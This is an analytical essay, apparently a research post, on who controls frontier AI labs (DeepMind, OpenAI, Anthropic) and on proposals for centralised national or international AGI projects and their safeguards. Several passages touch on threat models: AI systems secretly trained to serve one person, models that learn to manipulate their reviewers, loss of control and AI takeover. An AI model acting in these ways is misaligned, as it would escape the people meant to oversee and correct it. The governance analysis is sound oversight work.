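The investor Peter Thiel contributed £1.4 million of the first £2 million raised by Legg's company, DeepMind, according to *DeepMind and Google*, an article in The Economist's magazine *1843*. Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for $600 million. The sale earned the early investors a 5,000% return but ended any say they had as shareholders.

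Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, had spent much of 2013 negotiating the terms, seeking Google's money and computing power without losing control. The two companies signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which barred Google from unilaterally taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property. An ethics board would have sole control of any AGI that DeepMind created, as 9to5Google reports from the same article. In Legg's plan, a safety-minded parent restrains its teams, but at DeepMind the team's founders wanted protection from the parent.

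Three years after the sale, the Guardian was still asking where the board was, in *Whatever happened to the DeepMind AI ethics board Google promised?*

DeepMind's leaders also spent years seeking more independence. Their proposals included a partial spin-out and a legal structure that non-profit groups use, according to Singh (2021) in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* Google ended the talks in April 2021, and an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives was to review DeepMind's work. Google was covering DeepMind's large losses (*DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*), so DeepMind could hardly threaten to leave. Both accounts rely on the same Wall Street Journal report.

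In April 2023, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, and put Hassabis in charge of both. An outright owner can evidently move people and results between teams. In August 2026, Hassabis handed day-to-day control to Koray Kavukcuoglu, who reports directly to Google's chief executive. *Google's DeepMind is having an identity crisis* (Nolan, 2026) reports that several engineers fear the "firewall" between DeepMind and Google is breaking down. Google disputes this and says DeepMind keeps its research autonomy.

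The ethics board may still formally have power over AGI, but that power would take effect only once DeepMind had built an AGI, and Google has had years to change everything else in the meantime. A safety-focused parent would do better to have powers that it uses from the first year, so that any attempt to weaken them becomes apparent early.

Google is now closer than most companies to running a portfolio. It has its own laboratory and is backing Discovery Loop, a start-up that its departing chief scientist, Jeff Dean, is forming to build models that improve themselves with little or no human help. It also plans to invest up to $40 billion in Anthropic, $30 billion of which depends on performance milestones, according to Engadget's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping down* (2026). Google is therefore paying for progress, as Legg's proposed parent organisation would, but it is a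 commercial company and these milestones are not safety conditions.

Withholding the $30 billion might not have much effect either. Anthropic has $131 billion in cash, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the document the company filed before selling shares to the public.

### OpenAI's non-profit

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory, with $1 billion in pledges from its founders. By 2019 it needed more money than a non-profit could raise, so it created a for-profit arm, capped investors' returns at 100 times their investment, and left the non-profit's board in charge. The board had unusual formal power, since it could dismiss the chief executive and did not answer to the investors.

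The board used that power on 17 November 2023, when four of its six members removed Sam Altman and said he had not been "consistently candid" with them. More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors, signed the letter and said he regretted his part in the removal. Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had removed him left (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

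The episode shows that a legal right to dismiss the chief executive gives a board little control if nearly everyone can follow him to a rival. It did not test whether a board can stop a dangerous system, since an independent review found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not concern about safety. The board also gave little explanation, and one with clear evidence of danger might have kept more of the staff on its side. Many employees also had a financial reason to want the chief executive back, because the crisis threatened a planned sale of their shares.

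That same month, Amodei rejected a proposal to merge OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic's Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025). A parent that owned both companies could have ordered the merger, but it could not have forced the staff to stay.

When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, its commercial company became a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received a 26% stake. Under a memorandum with California's attorney general, it can also appoint and remove every director of the commercial company. The $122 billion round valued the company at $852 billion, so the new shares made up about 14% of it. That would normally cut a 26% stake to about 22%, but the foundation's power over the board doesn't shrink when OpenAI sells shares.

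The memorandum also explicitly authorises the foundation's Safety and Security Committee to halt a release, even if the model meets the company's safety thresholds. Legg's parent organisation would need this power, which the non-profit did not explicitly have in 2023.

The main doubt is whether the people who hold these powers are independent enough to use them. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the commercial board. Ellen Aprill, a tax law professor whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, thinks that in their position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Expands Board With Fintech, Banking Leaders Ahead Of Potential IPO* reports that OpenAI added the chief executives of two banks to its board in July 2026, before a possible share listing. Two appointments partly address this doubt. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only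 on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the foundation's board in September 2026 and attends the commercial board as a non-voting observer.

By default, though, Altman or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release. The committee must therefore be willing to overrule Altman, even though earlier directors lost their seats for dismissing him. OpenAI announced the decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra as its own, so that episode doesn't show what would happen if the committee and Altman disagreed.

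### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI over disagreements about safety, and they designed a different arrangement. In 2023 the company created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which should have five trustees with no financial interest in the company. When Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, it divided the votes between three groups:

- The trust holds a single Class T share, with which it elects and removes four of the seven directors.
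- The seven founders hold a single Class F share through a company called Founder LLC. It carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other three directors.
- Everyone who owns ordinary shares has the remaining 49.9%, as Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains.

According to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, Anthropic cannot dilute either special share by issuing more stock. A majority of the founders decides how to vote the Class F share, so four founders can outvote all the public investors combined.

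The trust has power over management, but only through the directors it elects. It cannot dismiss the chief executive itself, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes. Suppose the trust wants to halt a release and the other three directors side with management. All four of the trust's directors must then vote to halt it. If each has an independent 90% chance of doing so under pressure, all four will do so only 66% of the time. The trust could replace a director who wavered, but perhaps not before the release. The decision also might not reach the board. Kevin Frazier, a law professor quoted by Stokel-Walker, has not seen any explicit rule that it must.

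On thezvi's reading of the filing, Anthropic's founders and employees can also overrule the trust if they act together. This would give them a legal way to prevail, whereas OpenAI's staff had to threaten to resign to defeat their board in 2023.

Whether this makes Anthropic less safe depends on whether the trustees or the founders are more cautious. thezvi thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health, and the board's safety and risk committee consists of the head of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* The founders have worked on AI safety for much longer. They also helped choose the first trustees, which may have preserved the company's mission but makes it harder to know how independent the trustees are.

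Anthropic's structure guards against pressure from investors better than it guards against the founders' own decisions. In its filing, Anthropic tells investors that its public purpose may lead it to delay or abandon opportunities. thezvi finds a claim in the same document that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to improve its own AI. A founder who believes this will find it very hard to stop, even without pressure from shareholders. The trust had existed for more than two years when Anthropic weakened its pledge to pause, and no public dispute has yet tested whether the trustees can stop something the founders want.

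The trust's power will grow once most of the founders have left and the Class F share disappears. The board will then divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which makes it harder for an outside buyer to take over quickly. Staggered terms could also delay a necessary correction.

At all three companies, founders sought or designed the original safeguards. This matters for Legg's plan because strong teams can choose their investors. A parent that insists on a veto will tend to attract teams that already agree with it and teams that nobody else wants to fund. The veto is most valuable over teams that do not already agree with the parent, though those that do are still useful to have.

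### Safety-minded investors and the charge of acceleration

Some funders who worried about AI backed several laboratories without setting up a parent. Thiel was an early example. *Create a Direct Friendly AGI Investment Vehicle*, a forum post written before Google bought DeepMind, notes that his group had invested in both DeepMind and Vicarious and that he knew about the problem of making AI friendly. Around that time, another forum commenter cited Legg's suggestion and claimed to know at least three people who were using investments in AGI companies to push those companies towards safety.

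Jaan Tallinn, who made his fortune helping to build Skype, thought much like Legg. In *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011), he put the chance of dying in an AGI disaster "in double digits". He wanted a diversity of research teams and many more that were safety-conscious, since he knew of only two to five such teams. Dario Amodei, who was also on the call, doubted that the idea of "friendly AI" would apply to what actually happened. Tallinn later invested in DeepMind, and ten years after the call he led Anthropic's first large funding round, of $124 million.

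In 2017 Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million over three years, and Karnofsky joined the board. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than the money. In terms of formal power, the grant was excellent value, because it equalled only 3% of what OpenAI's founders had pledged and the non-profit board controlled everything. Karnofsky left the board in 2021. Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy employee, joined that year and was later one of the four directors who removed Altman, but she lost her seat within days of his removal.

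Critics accuse these funders of speeding up the AGI race and getting little control in return. One forum critic argues that people worried about AI should have worked together to stop another AGI company from getting started. Early money from respected safety advocates may also have helped Anthropic recruit people who would otherwise not have joined. Wei Dai declined a chance to invest in Anthropic because he didn't want to signal approval of its plans, contribute to the risk, or become biased in its favour.

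Tallinn has replied to this charge in some detail. He describes his policy as, roughly, "invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety". He calls the criticism fair in one respect, since investors should consider what happens if everyone like them follows the same policy. But he gives several reasons for continuing:

- In his view "prominent AI founders have no trouble raising funds", and Anthropic would probably have found ordinary venture capital from the start.
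- The richer he is, the more he gives away.
- His donations are most useful if AI advances quickly, which is also when his investments gain the most.

He adds that when he imagines a world in which he had refused to invest in Anthropic, it doesn't seem obviously better.

The argument that the money was replaceable is probably right about Anthropic, which later raised enormous sums. But it also weakens the case that Tallinn had influence. If venture capitalists would have replaced his money at once, he sped up the race very little, but he also could not have changed much by threatening to withhold it. The harder his money was to replace, the more influence he had and the more responsibility he bears for the race. A funder can avoid this trade-off only by getting something that a replacement would not have wanted, such as a safety veto. Tallinn thinks Anthropic's founders wanted to keep venture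 capital's profit motive from shaping their early strategy. If so, he did some good simply by taking the place of an investor who would have pushed harder for profit.

Funding a company doesn't by itself give the funder control. The crypto exchange FTX, whose founder Sam Bankman-Fried also supported AI safety, later put $500 million into Anthropic, but in non-voting shares. After FTX collapsed in 2022, its administrators sold the shares to other investors, including a company owned by Abu Dhabi's government. A parent in Legg's plan would need to protect its rights against both dilution and its own bankruptcy.

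Tallinn's policy of investing and donating the proceeds doesn't require control. Suppose an early investor's 2% of a company falls to 0.8% after four funding rounds. That stake is too small to decide anything, but it would be worth about $12 billion if the company were valued at $1.5 trillion, as KSL expected for Anthropic's listing. Tallinn acknowledges that he cannot easily sell such stakes and that his policy therefore works badly if AGI comes very soon. An investor whose donations depend on a company's share price also has a reason not to criticise the company.

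The evidence is mixed on whether funding another strong laboratory intensified the AI race. The lead among AI models has changed hands often since Anthropic first took it, which fits that charge. But Google and others were also catching up with OpenAI, and Anthropic might have existed without these investors. The criticism that funders lose control is easier to support. Open Philanthropy's ties to OpenAI gave it no lasting influence there, and DeepMind's early investors lost their shares when Google bought the company. Tallinn complains that "sign uncertainty sucks", meaning that a funder often cannot tell whether a grant does good or harm.

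### Who could be the parent now

A parent paying for a leading developer today would need far more money than these funders have spent. Anthropic owes SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity under one contract alone, according to Next Wave Wire's *OpenAI’s $250 Million Jobs Push Arrives as Wall Street Prepares* (2026). The table shows how long various sums would cover that contract.

| Source of money | Amount | Time it would cover |
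|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation, all its interests in OpenAI at the end of 2025 | $167 billion | 11 years |
| OpenAI Foundation, pledge for health and AI resilience | $25 billion | 20 months |
| OpenAI Foundation, planned minimum for 2026 | $1 billion | 24 days |
| ARIA's whole Safeguarded AI programme | £59 million | 2 days |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes much of Tallinn's giving, in 2024 | $41 million | 1 day |
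| Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI | $30 million | 17 hours |
| One early investment by a safety-themed venture fund | $100,000 | 3½ minutes |

The last row refers to the Safe Artificial Intelligence Fund, which Geoff Ralston, a former president of the start-up programme Y Combinator, launched in 2025. Funds of this kind mostly back companies that make safety or security products, not teams trying to build AGI. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, spends hundreds of millions of dollars a year across all its causes, but that entire sum would pay for only weeks of the contract.

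A small parent doesn't have to pay for everything, though. It could invest early, ask for a veto over releases instead of a large stake, and leave commercial investors to pay for the expensive stages. Anthropic's special shares show that a company can create a share with fixed votes and no claim on profits, and a young team could give its parent a similar share that carries the veto. A hundred investments of $100,000 would cost only $10 million. But few of the hundred teams would have any real chance of overtaking the existing laboratories, and the most promising might refuse the terms. Later investors might also refuse to invest unless the parent gave up its veto, and to keep it the parent would have to turn down a very good offer.

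Only the OpenAI Foundation has assets on the scale of a leading developer. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) relays the New York Times' description of it as the largest charity in the United States. It gave away only about $7.6 million in 2024, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026), and about $41 million in 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). The $1 billion planned for 2026 covers life sciences, jobs and community programmes as well as AI resilience, and the foundation has not proposed to fund rival AGI teams.

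The foundation would also have a conflict of interest as their parent. Nearly all its wealth depends on OpenAI, so a 10% fall in the company's value would cost it about $17 billion, roughly 400 times what it gave away in 2025. Halting an important release could easily cause such a fall, as could a competitor the foundation had funded. The foundation could reduce the conflict by gradually selling shares and holding other assets, without losing its right to appoint OpenAI's directors, which doesn't depend on the size of its stake.

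Public agencies have smaller AI safety budgets than the foundation, but they can gain control without buying it. ARIA can attach conditions to its grants, though these only affect teams that want the grants. California's attorney general had a stronger position in 2025 because OpenAI wanted the state not to object to its reorganisation. Without investing in OpenAI, the state got it to agree in writing that the safety committee could stop a release.

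## A single national or international project

A national government could go much further than California did with OpenAI. It could buy AI companies, decide which of them may train new models, or close all but one. People who want to centralise AGI development now usually expect one government, or several together, to run the project, whereas the Singularity Institute hoped to do the work itself.

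### From a small team to a state project

The Institute's team would have had to finish before outside developers. A state project could absorb those developers or shut them down. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes how the United States might do this without formally nationalising any company. The Defense Production Act lets the president compel companies to accept contracts that promote national defence. It also lets the president control who gets the materials and facilities those contracts require. If the government took most of the country's AI computing power this way, nobody else could train a leading model. Hastings-Woodhouse adds that people dispute whether this would work in practice, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

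Most proposals for a state project also drop the requirement of proof. In the earlier comparison of funding plans, the chance of a safe outcome was 30% if the funder did nothing, and about 33% if it funded a very safe small team with a 5% chance of being first. Suppose a state project has an 80% chance of being first. If its system is 50% likely to be safe, the chance of a safe outcome is 0.30 + 0.80 × (0.50 − 0.30), or 46%. If its system is only 20% likely to be safe, the chance falls to 22%, which is worse than doing nothing. A small team with the same unsafe design would lower the chance by only half a percentage point, because it probably wouldn't be first. A project that is likely to be first therefore needs higher safety standards than one that isn't, yet these proposals usually set lower standards than the Institute did.

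### Manhattan, CERN and MAGIC

The wartime atomic bomb project is the most popular model. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar case that year in his essay series *Situational Awareness*. Both want the United States to build AGI before China does.

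Ackerman (2026) wants a government takeover for a very different reason. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, he calls on the American left to expropriate the AI companies because he considers them deeply dangerous and increasingly part of the security state. He and the Commission could support the same law but disagree about almost everything the resulting project did.

Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. One difference is that a national AGI project would take over several existing company efforts, whereas no American company was building an atomic bomb before the government started.

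CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva that many countries fund jointly, is the usual model for an international project. Juijn and colleagues proposed a "CERN for AI" for the European Union in 2024. Such a laboratory could include the whole world or only Western allies. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, thinks it would be fairer than an American project and easier for other powers to accept, but he doubts that it could keep secrets with staff from all over the world or keep pace with companies.

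In 2025, William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar suggested Intelsat as a model for an international AGI project. Intelsat was an international consortium that built a satellite network and gave its members votes roughly in proportion to their investment and use. Neither Intelsat nor CERN has had the power to stop competitors. The Soviet Union and its allies built a rival to Intelsat called Intersputnik, and several other countries launched their own satellites.

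In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC). It would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, because its member states would ban all other advanced AI development. If the ban held, the chance of a safe outcome would equal the chance that the consortium's own system was safe.

MAGIC is close to what Yudkowsky called a unanimous strategy in 2006, a kind he considered hopeless because a single defector ruins it. Its supporters could reply that very few countries can obtain enough advanced chips to defect. This is probably true now, but it will become less true if better methods let people build AGI with less hardware.

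### Racing with China

Hadshar and Tom Davidson examined the national version most carefully in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024, updated March 2025). They mostly use "Western" to mean American, and compare one project with several on racing, concentration of power and security.

A single project would reduce racing between American companies, though perhaps not by much. Teams inside the project might still compete, regulation could slow the companies down without merging them, and competition sometimes rewards safety.

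The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. A country with a long lead can slow down at the most dangerous stage, so going faster now might allow more caution later. Suppose the United States would reach AGI in 48 months and China in 60, a 12-month lead. If a merged US project pools everyone's computing power and works 25% faster, it finishes in just over 38 months, and the lead grows to nearly 22 months. But China might centralise its own projects in response. If it also became 25% faster, it would finish in 48 months, and the American lead would shrink to less than ten months. A Chinese speed-up of about 19% would be enough to return the lead to 12 months.

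The merged project may not be faster. Forethought says it could be slowed by bureaucracy, a loss of new ideas, or Chinese interference, such as a blockade of Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. If the merger made the United States 10% slower and China carried on as before, its lead over China would fall to under seven months.

A long lead also helps only if the leader uses it to be careful. A government that has justified the project by the need to beat China will find it politically hard to stop once it is ahead. Other countries may act before they know whether the leader will be careful. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, a forum post that argues for keeping power dispersed, warns that nuclear powers might attack first if they expected one project to take control of the world, though it does not estimate how likely this is. Hastings-Woodhouse wants detailed plans for dealing with this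 danger.

### Concentration of power

Forethought worries most about the power that a single project would give to a few people. Rival companies have the skill to spot each other's misconduct and a reason to expose it. They also have to sell good systems to keep their customers, so people outside the companies get access to advanced AI. A single project could keep its best system to itself. It would probably also work closely with the government, leaving fewer independent centres of power.

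In the worst case, someone inside the project could train its AI systems to serve one person while appearing to serve the public. With no comparable project elsewhere, few outsiders would have the expertise to notice. A small group with such systems might seize power and keep it permanently.

The Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent for oversight. Only a handful of congressional leaders knew it existed. Bostrom points out that even Vice-President Harry Truman learned of it only after President Roosevelt died.

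A government could limit the project's power by letting many companies adapt the project's models and sell access to them, and by barring the project from lobbying or investing in media companies. Hadshar and Davidson reply that a government could reverse these policies, whereas competing companies have to offer access to survive.

The contrast may be slightly overstated, because a government can also end competition, and a company with a large enough lead might no longer need customers. But a government would have to act publicly to end competition, for example by closing companies, while a secret project could quietly stop following its own rules.

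*Multipolar AI is Underrated* adds that people who want power would compete to run the only project, and that the most ruthless would often win. It also lists dangers of a world with several powers, including wider access to biological weapons and a constant risk that one of many AI developers will attempt a takeover. It concludes only that such a world deserves more attention than it gets.

### Security against theft

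Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers set during training, can run the model on their own hardware. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND report which found that companies may be unable to protect their weights from a determined state without government help.

A single project would have fewer systems to secure and could use the government's best protection, but it would also be more attractive to attackers. Suppose four companies each face one attack, and each attack independently has a 20% chance of success. The chance that at least one company has its model weights stolen is 59%. A single project that faced one such attack would have a 20% risk. But if all four attackers targeted the project and its defences were no better than the companies', its risk would also be 59%. Merging therefore helps if it improves the defences or deters some attackers, and a government project would probably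 have better defences.

Hadshar and Davidson think government could instead provide or require strong security at several companies. One reader objected that the result would be only as secure as the weakest company. This objection is partly right, because if three of the four companies cut their risk to 5% and the fourth stays at 20%, the chance of at least one theft is still 31%. If all four reach 5%, the chance is 19%, slightly lower than for the single project with one attacker. A strict minimum standard for all the companies would therefore reduce the risk more than further improvements at the best three.

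The harm from a theft also depends on how capable the stolen model is. Anyone can already download models that trail the best by about four months, so a thief would gain little by stealing weights from a company further behind than that. The company with the weakest security is most dangerous when it also has one of the best models.

Another reader thought Forethought should have compared projects at the same level of capability rather than on the same date. If a merged project moves faster, it will have a dangerous model sooner, with less time to build its defences first. Hadshar and Davidson think centralising is more likely to keep weights away from terrorists than from China, which has more skill and would try harder to steal from a rival national project.

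### The verdict and the objections to it

Hadshar and Davidson of Forethought are very uncertain, but their best guess is that centralising would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. Their firmest claim is that nobody should be confident that centralising would be good. They also think that how well either arrangement is run matters more than the choice between one project and several.

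Some readers thought the analysis gave too little weight to loss of control over AI. Concentrated human power matters only if the AI obeys the people who built it. Hadshar and Davidson put the chance of disaster from misaligned AI below 10%, and they acknowledge that a higher figure could change their conclusion.

The case for centralising depends heavily on the estimated risk of losing control of AI. Suppose that centralising removes a fifth of that risk but adds four percentage points to the risk of permanent dictatorship, and that the two outcomes are equally bad. Someone who puts the risk of losing control at 10% should oppose centralising, because it would remove two points of risk and add four. Someone who puts it at 50% should support centralising, because it would remove ten points.

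People who accept the urn argument, that each AGI built adds another chance of an unsafe one, might expect centralising to remove much more than a fifth of the risk. Hadshar and Davidson doubt that centralising would remove much, because they expect it to intensify the race with China. The two sides disagree about both numbers, and better evidence about how China would respond could settle at least part of the disagreement.

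Another objection is that centralising would usefully slow AI progress a great deal. On this view, the bureaucracy that Hadshar and Davidson count as a drawback gives safety research time to catch up. The reader who wants to compare projects at equal capability assumes instead that a merged project would be faster. Both could be right about different projects, since the Commission's version would have orders to race, while MAGIC could move as slowly as its members liked. A slow American project would give safety research less time if Chinese developers kept going.

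Some readers also worried about competence. One started drafting an argument about a US-led project but stopped after concluding that the government of the day would appoint a leader who did not understand the danger. That judgement could change after an election, but a ten-year project will be run by several different governments.

People sometimes argue that this whole debate is pointless because centralisation is inevitable. They expect costs to rise until only one project can afford to continue, the leader to pull decisively ahead once AI does its own research, or the government to take control for national security. Forethought answers each of these:

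- Rising costs reduce the number of projects but need not reduce it to one. If AGI earns $300 billion and costs $100 billion to develop, two companies that split the revenue would still make $50 billion each.
- A government could limit the leader's advantage, for example by requiring it to sell rivals the weights of models that it trained with a tenth of the computing power of its best one.
- Governments usually get advanced weapons from private contractors, so national security does not require a single project.

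These answers show that centralisation is avoidable, though the requirement to sell weights would also spread dangerous models more widely.

### Who could enforce the safeguards

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the United States should centralise AGI development, but she proposes seven safeguards in case it does. She drew on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance. The table lists each safeguard and who, if anyone, could still act if the project's leaders ignored it and the president supported them.

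| Safeguard | Who would hold authority | Who could act against the project and the president |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of dangerous capabilities, with a channel for dissent | Technical staff report to the project's Board and the executive branch | Whistleblowers, if the law protects them |
| Emergency pauses and checkpoints | Any technical employee at first, then the Board; the president can also order a halt | The Board, if staff obey it |
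| An expert Board with legal powers | The Board, under an act of Congress | Congress and the courts |
| Audit and risk monitoring | A special inspector general and an internal team | Congress, once it has a report |
| Intelligence and crisis planning | An office in the Defense Department | Nobody outside the executive branch |
| Technology to verify treaties | A national laboratory outside the project | Foreign governments, if they share the technology |
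| Limits on research by AI systems | The Board | The Board, if it gets honest data |

The Board would have the most important job, because a model could proceed only if a supermajority of the Board approved. Technical teams would have to present the Board with a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe in a particular setting. They would do this before pre-training, after pre-training, before anyone used the model inside the project, and before the model got access to more systems or data.

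This brings back part of the Institute's original plan, since the builders must again show that a design is safe before they continue. A safety case is a lower standard than a mathematical proof, but Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that anyone can yet write a convincing one for a much more capable system. She concludes that the project will probably have to pause and should prepare to do so.

Suppose the Board has five members, four of whom must approve a system, and each has an independent 30% chance of wrongly approving a dangerous one. The Board then makes that mistake about 3% of the time. If the president replaces two members with people who always approve, the figure rises to 22%. This is a realistic concern because she would model the appointments partly on those of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and in June 2025 President Trump dismissed one of its commissioners, Christopher Hanson,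 who said the dismissal was without cause. Congress could pass a law limiting the president's power to dismiss Board members, but it would have little effect if the courts did not uphold it.

Emergency pauses work better against accidents than against leaders determined to continue. Any worried technical employee could halt a training run through a designated colleague, who would have no contact with the model in case it had learned to manipulate people. Extending the halt would require approval from increasingly senior people, and finally the Board. But the colleague would still work for the project, so its leaders could appoint someone who always found a reason to delay the halt.

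How often a developer reports depends on the rules. In the company policies that Hastings-Woodhouse compares, OpenAI ran new tests each time effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) doubled, Anthropic each time it quadrupled, and Google DeepMind each time it grew sixfold. A hundredfold increase would require six rounds of tests at OpenAI, three at Anthropic and two at Google DeepMind.

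Once AI systems do most of the research, even frequent reports may not be enough. If AI makes research 30 times faster, a team of 20 human reviewers would have to grow to about 600 to check the work as thoroughly as before. She therefore wants a hard limit on the speed-up. The Board would need its own way to measure the speed-up, since the project's leaders would have an incentive to understate it.

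An office that tracks foreign progress could help prevent the project from misjudging its rivals and taking excessive risks as a result. Several Manhattan Project scientists later believed that inaccurate assessments of German and Soviet progress had led their project to do this. One proposal would keep the office separate from the teams that build AGI, who might exaggerate a foreign threat to justify going faster, but both would still answer to the same president.

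Verification is the safeguard that people outside the United States could best enforce. Engineers could build controls into AI chips that detect or block forbidden training runs, and according to one proposal, prototypes would take around 18 months of concerted work. Bostrom describes a related device to protect foreign investors. Several countries would hold cryptographic keys, and a data centre would run only while enough of them sent it regular signals. With nine countries and a minimum of six signals, any four could shut it down by withholding theirs. The same device could enforce a safety agreement, but the United States would have to give up sole control of its own project in advance. A government that centralises AGI to beat its rivals is unlikely to do that.

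### Designs between one project and many

Bostrom proposes to leave AGI to companies but let investors everywhere own shares in them. His "open global investment" model could involve one company or several. Governments would set safety rules and could block a release or halt development, but they would promise not to nationalise the companies. Rival countries could buy shares, perhaps up to 20% each, which would give them some influence and less reason to race or sabotage.

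In the version with one company, the government would help the chosen firm pull ahead by subsidising it, letting it buy its competitors, and restricting their access to chips. The company could then pause without a domestic rival overtaking it. He does not say which version is better, because he thinks that depends on whether AGI is more like an ordinary technology or a uniquely dangerous one.

He also argues that share ownership is fairer than nationalisation. A project that belonged equally to all Americans would exclude 95.8% of the world's people. On the Gini scale, where 0 means everyone owns the same amount and 1 means one person owns everything, it would score about 0.96, while he estimates that global share ownership scores 0.90 to 0.92.

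The comparison works better for profits than for control. In his example, some shares carry 1,000 votes each and others carry one. If 1% of the shares carried 1,000 votes each, the owners of that 1% would cast 91% of all votes. He suggests giving some of the 1,000-vote shares to founders, which could leave control in very few hands even if millions of people shared the profits.

Another compromise limits the central body to training the base models and testing their safety. More than five companies would then adapt the models, build products and compete to sell them. Forethought lists this among the designs worth exploring. This arrangement would remove the domestic race to train larger models and give the public several suppliers. However, the central body would have every new model first, including models that can do AI research, so its staff would still have a good opportunity to seize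 power.

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has suggested a coalition of laboratories that coordinate to develop several AGIs. The laboratories might start comparable training runs at the same time, each on its own computers. No single laboratory would then have an AGI that the others lacked, but every member would have to be secure and trustworthy.

The table places these designs by the questions that separated the two plans of 2009.

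| Plan | Designs tried | Teams | Who controls release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan-style project | As many as the government funds | Several, inside one project | One national government |
| CERN-style laboratory | As many as its members fund | One laboratory, perhaps with several teams | Its members, for its own systems only |
| MAGIC | As many as the consortium chooses | One institution, perhaps with several teams | Its members, for the whole world |
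| Open global investment, one company | The company's choice | One company, perhaps with several teams | The company, unless the government blocks it |
| Open global investment, several companies | Several | Several | Each company, unless the government blocks it |
| Central body for base models | One family of base models, adapted in many ways | One for base models, more than five for products | The central body for models, companies for products |
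| Coalition of laboratories | Several | Several | The members together |

The coalition comes closest to Legg's plan because it would have several designs and joint control, although its laboratories would have no common owner. A Manhattan-style project could also run a portfolio like his internally. The central body for base models would be the most vulnerable to a dead end, because every company would depend on the same models.

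### Government action by late 2026

In June 2025, Bostrom wrote that no international body was running a leading AGI project, and that no national government was publicly known to be running one. In 2026, the United States government became much more involved in AI safety, but it worked with separate companies instead of merging them.

In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let a Commerce Department centre evaluate early versions of their models before release (GigaLaw, *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*). In August, the White House met the leading companies to clear up confusion about the rules for frontier models. It kept the resulting rulebook private, and smaller laboratories complained (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*).

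The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. Trump signed it with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Each company that signed promised to monitor its own models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an external auditor, and put an independent board committee in charge of oversight.

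The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it does not create a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. Each company can therefore choose who checks its safeguards and how. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop shared standards, but this is a much looser arrangement than a joint laboratory.

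The accord assumes that companies will continue to develop the technology separately. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes it as saying that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". At the signing, Trump said there would be a winner and a loser and probably no second place. This is close to Yudkowsky's first-mover effect, which people often use to argue for a single project, but Trump left the companies to compete.

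The companies have asked for an exemption from competition law so that they can work together on safety. A coalition of laboratories would probably need one too. Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026), an opinion column, calls the request dubious and argues that the accord makes it unnecessary. But the accord doesn't clearly solve the legal problem, because a promise to the president does not change competition law.

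The same column reports that several leading developers have committed computing power worth $2.4 billion to the Genesis Mission, a government programme that uses AI for scientific research. The order that launched it in November 2025 compared its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. But $2.4 billion would cover less than two months of Anthropic's computing contract with SpaceX, and the developers continue to build their own models.

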